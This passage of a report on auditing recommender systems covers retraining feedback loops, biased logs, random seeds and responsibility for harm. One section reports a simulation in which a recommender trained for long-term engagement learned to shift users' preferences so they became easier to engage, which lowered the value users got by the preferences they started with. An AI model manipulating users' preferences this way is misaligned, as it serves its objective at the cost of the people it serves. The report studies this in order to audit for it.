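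Barlacchi and colleagues retrained their recommenders every month for two simulated years and varied how often shoppers followed the recommendations. When shoppers followed them more often, each person's purchases became more evenly spread across items, but under most recommenders the shop's total sales became more concentrated. Shoppers' purchases became up to 110% more similar to each other under LightGCN, a recommender based on the network of users and items, but up to 33% less similar under NeuMF, a neural network. Both models used the same data and retraining schedule, so an auditor can't assume from retraining alone that a feedback loop causes a particular kind of harm.

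*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), a later simulation of shopping and music, tracked consumption month by month. It found that each person's consumption became less varied over time, however often people followed recommendations. The paper attributes this to the feedback loop, but the decline also occurred when nobody followed recommendations. In that case, it must come from the simulated users, who chose from lists of 40% popular items and 40% items from their own past.

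An auditor who watches real feeds narrow over a year faces the same problem, because people's interests may narrow anyway. Comparing groups at the same point in time is safer. In the shopping simulation, one recommender produced a Gini coefficient for sales of 0.95 when everyone followed it, compared with 0.71 when nobody did. The coefficient is 0 if every item sells equally well and close to 1 if a few items take nearly all sales. The gap is good evidence of the recommender's effect in the simulation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of retraining, which took place monthly in every run.

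#### An experiment with sleep reminders

The best live evidence comes from *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026). In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video apps tried to reduce late-night use. For about a week, it raised the scores of clips in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. The boost applied to a random 10% of users, only between 1 and 5 a.m., and ended for each user once one such clip had appeared.

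Late-night use in this group rose by 14.75% compared with the control group and was still 3.6% higher eight weeks after the campaign. Games also took up a share of the group's feeds about 3.9% larger than in the control group's feeds, both during the campaign and over the next eight weeks, while the share for books was about 2.4% smaller.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender had underestimated the demand for celebrity videos and related entertainment, and that it learned from reactions the app would not have collected without the campaign. But the researchers observed the feeds, not the model. A feed can also change without any retraining when a person's viewing history changes, and TikTok's feed adapted to new bots within about 200 videos. Or people may have got used to staying up, and late-night viewers may watch more games. Luo and colleagues' explanation also fits poorly with the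 finding that celebrity entertainment itself gained less than games did, at 1.5% during the campaign and 0.6% afterwards.

It would have helped to stop retraining the model for half of each group. If the share of games had risen just as much in that half, retraining could not have been the reason.

#### Breaking the loop

On the imaginary video app, an auditor could randomly divide children's accounts into three groups for eight weeks and use the same scoring rule for all of them. Suppose stunt clips start at 6% of the feed:

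| Model that the group gets | Stunt clips after eight weeks |
|---|---|
| Frozen at the start | 7% |
| Retrained weekly on reactions to its own feeds | 12% |
| Retrained weekly on reactions to randomly chosen videos | 7% |

These results would suggest that the loop adds about five percentage points. The third group guards against the staleness in Chaney and colleagues' comparison, because its model keeps learning about new videos without learning from its own recommendations. If stunt clips had reached 12% in that group too, the more likely explanation would be a real change in taste or supply that the frozen model hadn't learned.

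Each group needs its own model and logs. Platforms normally train one model on everyone's reactions, so a change in one group can affect the others. Luo and colleagues think this may have happened in their experiment, which would make their estimates too low.

The third group also needs a randomly served slice of traffic, meaning a small fraction of places in the feed that the platform fills with random eligible videos. The average user of the Chinese app gets about 400 videos a day, so a 1% slice would be four. With 100,000 children, that makes 400,000 random showings a day, and 8,000 of them will be stunt clips if 2% of eligible videos are. Such a slice should reduce use of the platform far less than the fully random feed in Kalra's experiment did. But no responsible auditor would serve self-harm videos to children at random, so this test isn't available for the worst material.

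An auditor can test whether successive versions of the model rank stunt clips higher without exposing anyone to the clips. The auditor gives each model the company deployed over the past year the same recorded requests, shortlists and weights, then measures the share of stunt clips near the top of the rankings. If that share rises from 6% under January's model to 12% under December's, the model's predictions must have changed.

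They may have changed because children came to like stunts more. A random slice can settle this for clips that are safe enough to include. If December's model predicts that children will watch a stunt clip for 20 seconds, but they watch randomly served stunt clips for eight, the model overestimates how long they will watch. This test requires archived models, which a company may not have kept. Freezing a live model requires either the company's cooperation or a power to order experiments, which the DSA doesn't clearly give the Commission.

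### Biased logs

Logs can bias a model even if the company trains it only once. People can react only to what the app shows them, which causes exposure bias, and they pay more attention to items near the top of a list, which causes position bias. Chaney and colleagues modelled position bias with a function that gives the tenth item about 16% as much attention as the first. Luo and colleagues note that viewers at least briefly consider each video on apps that play one at a time, so position probably matters less there.

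The standard correction is inverse propensity weighting. It divides each reaction by the probability that the app would show that item to that person:

Estimated total = Σᵢ yᵢ / pᵢ

Here yᵢ is 1 if the person liked the item and 0 otherwise, and pᵢ is the probability of showing it. Suppose 30% of viewers like stunt clips and 30% like cooking videos, but the app shows stunt clips 900 times and cooking videos 100 times. The raw counts are 270 and 30 likes, which makes stunt clips look nine times as popular. Dividing each count by its share of exposure gives 270/0.9 = 300 and 30/0.1 = 300, so they are equally popular.

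A simple like rate would also have worked here, since both themes have a rate of 30%. Weighting becomes necessary when the app chooses who sees what. Suppose half of 1,000 viewers are stunt fans, who like 50% of stunt clips, and the others like 10%. The average is 30%, but the app shows the clips mostly to fans:

| Viewers | Probability of showing a stunt clip | Clips shown | Likes | Likes ÷ probability |
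|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 fans | 0.9 | 450 | 225 | 250 |
| 500 others | 0.1 | 50 | 5 | 50 |
| All 1,000 | | 500 | 230 | 300 |

The raw like rate is 230/500, or 46%, while the weighted total gives the correct rate of 30%. A model that learned the raw rate and applied it to new accounts would overestimate their interest in stunts by about half.

#### When the correction fails

Weighting can't help with items the app never shows. If no teenage boy ever gets a cooking video, the probability of showing him one is zero and there are no reactions to divide by it. Only new data, such as a random slice, can supply the missing reactions.

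The platform also has to know how likely it was to show each item. Many recommenders always show the highest-scoring items, so for a given person and moment each item's probability is 1 or 0, and dividing by it can't correct the log. A company can solve this by adding some randomness to the ranking and logging the probabilities. Errors in the logged probabilities distort the corrected counts. If the log in the first example gave the cooking videos a probability of 0.05 instead of 0.1, their 30 likes would count as 600, and they would look twice as popular as stunt clips.

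Estimates for rarely shown items have high variance. If the app had shown cooking videos only ten times in 1,000, each like would count as 100, and the three expected likes would give an estimate of 300. But there is about a 15% chance of getting at most one like, which gives an estimate of 100 or less, and about a 15% chance of at least five, which gives 500 or more. Engineers often cap the weights to reduce this variance, but with a cap of 20 the expected estimate would be only 60, so most of the original bias would return.

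#### Testing whether the logs caused the harm

If the harm falls after the auditor retrains the model on corrected logs, that is not enough to show that the old logs caused it, because retraining on almost any altered data changes the recommendations. *Rank List Sensitivity of Recommender Systems to Interaction Perturbations* (2022) describes experiments in which one minimal random change to the training data altered every user's top ten, even with no randomness in the training, while overall accuracy stayed the same. The auditor therefore also needs placebo models, trained on logs with random changes of a similar size. The correction matters if it reduces the harm clearly more than the random changes do.

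The auditor should judge the corrected model by how well it predicts reactions from the random slice, rather than the old logs. As Chaney and colleagues point out, testing on the old logs favours recommenders similar to the one that produced them. A company could use such a test to argue that the correction had made its model worse.

Chaney and colleagues found in a first trial that weighting could make simulated users' behaviour less uniform and increase the value they got. But there is little evidence that such corrections last. Stoecker and colleagues screened 347 papers and found only 24 that tested a correction over several rounds of retraining or on live users. Of those, 54% measured only performance, such as clicks, which doesn't show whether harm decreased.

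For this test, the auditor needs logs of everything the app showed, including items people ignored, with each item's position and its probability of being shown. The auditor also needs to be able to retrain the platform's own model.

### Chance in training

A number called the seed determines the random choices in training, such as the model's starting values. Models trained with different seeds can be equally accurate overall but make different predictions for the same person, which *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) calls predictive multiplicity.

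Betello, Siciliano and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Robustness of Sequential Recommender Systems Against Training Data Perturbations*, trained each of two recommenders twice on public records of film ratings and visits to places, changing only the random seed. Accuracy mostly differed by less than 1%, and never by more than 4.7%, but the two runs' top-20 lists shared only about three items in the worst case and 14 or 15 in the best. In a drug-screening experiment in *From Benchmarks to the Bench* (2026), models with different seeds also scored almost equally well on a test but shared only about two of their top ten candidates.

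These experiments show that chance affects which items a person gets, but not that it affects how harmful the items are. Two runs could recommend different stunt clips but the same number of them, so an auditor has to compare the harm itself between runs.

To do this, the auditor retrains the model with, say, 19 new seeds on the same logs and with the same objective. Each copy then ranks the same recorded requests. If the deployed model recommends more stunt clips than all 19 copies, that would happen only one time in 20 if it were an ordinary run. The spread among the copies matters too:

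| Deployed model | 19 retrained copies | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 12% stunt clips | 5% to 7% | An unlucky training run |
| 12% | 11% to 13% | Something the runs have in common, such as the objective or the logs |
| 12% | 4% to 15% | The objective and the logs leave the amount of harm largely to chance |

In the third case, the company could train several models and deploy one that recommends few stunt clips. It would first have to start comparing training runs routinely. *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* (2025), a critique of research on recommenders, criticizes most studies for reporting a single run.

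An auditor who trains copies of a model to test for chance should use logs that predate the harm. Suppose the model that the company deployed in March recommended too many stunt clips by chance. By June the logs are full of reactions to those clips, and every copy trained on those logs may learn the same pattern. The auditor would see 20 similar models and wrongly rule out chance.

Companies may also choose between training runs. If a company trains five candidates and deploys the one that gets the most watch time in a live test, a candidate that recommends many stunt clips may win because of them. Although chance produced that candidate, the company deployed it because of the objective. An auditor should ask for the results of the rejected candidates as well.

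A platform could also test whether such differences affect people. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* describes an experiment that randomly assigned college-admissions reviewers to see scores from one of two equally accurate models. A platform could likewise randomly assign users to feeds from models trained with different seeds. Retraining a large commercial model 19 times would be expensive, and only the platform has the code, logs and computers to do it. Smaller copies would be cheaper to retrain, but their results might vary more or less between seeds than the real model's.

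### When the objective drives the artifact

These tests can show that retraining increased a harm without ruling out the objective as a cause. In the example where stunt clips grew from 55% to 96% of the feed, the growth required both like counts that were not corrected for exposure and a ranking rule that gave each theme a share proportional to the square of its likes. Correcting the counts would have stopped the growth and restored an even split. Making each theme's share proportional to its likes would also have stopped the growth, but would have left stunt clips at 55%.

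Auditors can ask whether a recommender with perfect predictions would have served the same feed. In that example it wouldn't, because viewers liked both themes equally, so the harm is a learning artifact. The sleep reminders are different if Luo and colleagues' explanation is right. The recommender then learned correctly what keeps people watching, and its greater accuracy kept them up later. Perfect predictions would have had the same effect sooner. In that case cleaner logs wouldn't fix the problem, because its cause is an objective that rewards use at 3 a.m.

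#### Recommenders that change what people want

The classification is hardest when a recommender changes people's preferences. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, argue that a system trained to maximise long-term engagement has an incentive to make people easier to satisfy. In their simulation, users with certain preferences were more predictable and so easier to engage. They judged the choices each recommender led users to make against the users' current preferences, their initial preferences and the preferences they would have developed with a random feed.

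| Recommender's goal | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that maximised long-term engagement did best when judged by users' current preferences, but only after changing those preferences. Its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by the preferences users started with.

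This strategy of changing people's tastes is a fault in the objective, because a perfectly trained system would change them even more effectively. It also looks like an artifact of training, because it emerged there without anyone specifying it. The recommender that maximised immediate engagement also shifted preferences, though less. Its objective did not reward later changes in taste, so that shift was a side effect of showing people the feed.

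A model that has already learned to shift users' preferences will go on doing so when frozen, so freezing it would not reveal the problem. The auditor could instead train two models on the same logs, one for immediate engagement and one for long-term engagement, and compare how users' preferences change under each. Carroll and colleagues propose doing this before deployment, using a model of users trained on past behaviour. Their method requires assumptions about how people choose, and the random feed they use as a baseline also influences people. They designed their simulation so that shifting preferences would increase engagement, and they acknowledged that nobody had yet measured how much real recommenders shift preferences.

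### Is a foreseeable artifact a design fault?

There is a good case that the company is responsible for harm from feedback loops and biased logs, because it decides how often to retrain, whether to serve a random slice and whether to log the probability of showing each item. Chaney and colleagues urged companies to record what their recommenders did along with how users behaved. Carroll and colleagues go further and make designers responsible for estimating preference shifts before deployment. They argue that an ordinary engagement objective puts no penalty on such shifts, and they want designers to state a nonzero penalty explicitly. The DSA also requires platforms to consider both recommender design and data practices, so calling a harm an artifact doesn't take it outside the law.

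The opposing argument is that people can know that feedback loops exist without knowing what a particular loop will do. Barlacchi and colleagues' simulated shoppers became more alike under one model and less alike under another, and the Chinese app's developers expected its reminders to send people to bed. There is also the practical objection that every recommender has some foreseeable errors, and if all of them count as faults in the objective, attributing harm to the objective no longer helps anyone decide what to repair.

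The practical objection is right about the cause, but it doesn't settle who is responsible. An auditor can classify the stunt clips as a learning artifact, so that the company repairs its logs or its retraining. A regulator can still hold the company responsible for failing to test for the artifact. Before anyone has compared the models, the company can plausibly say it didn't expect the loop to favour stunts. But if it leaves the model in place after its own comparison shows stunt clips rising from 6% to 12%, it does so knowingly.
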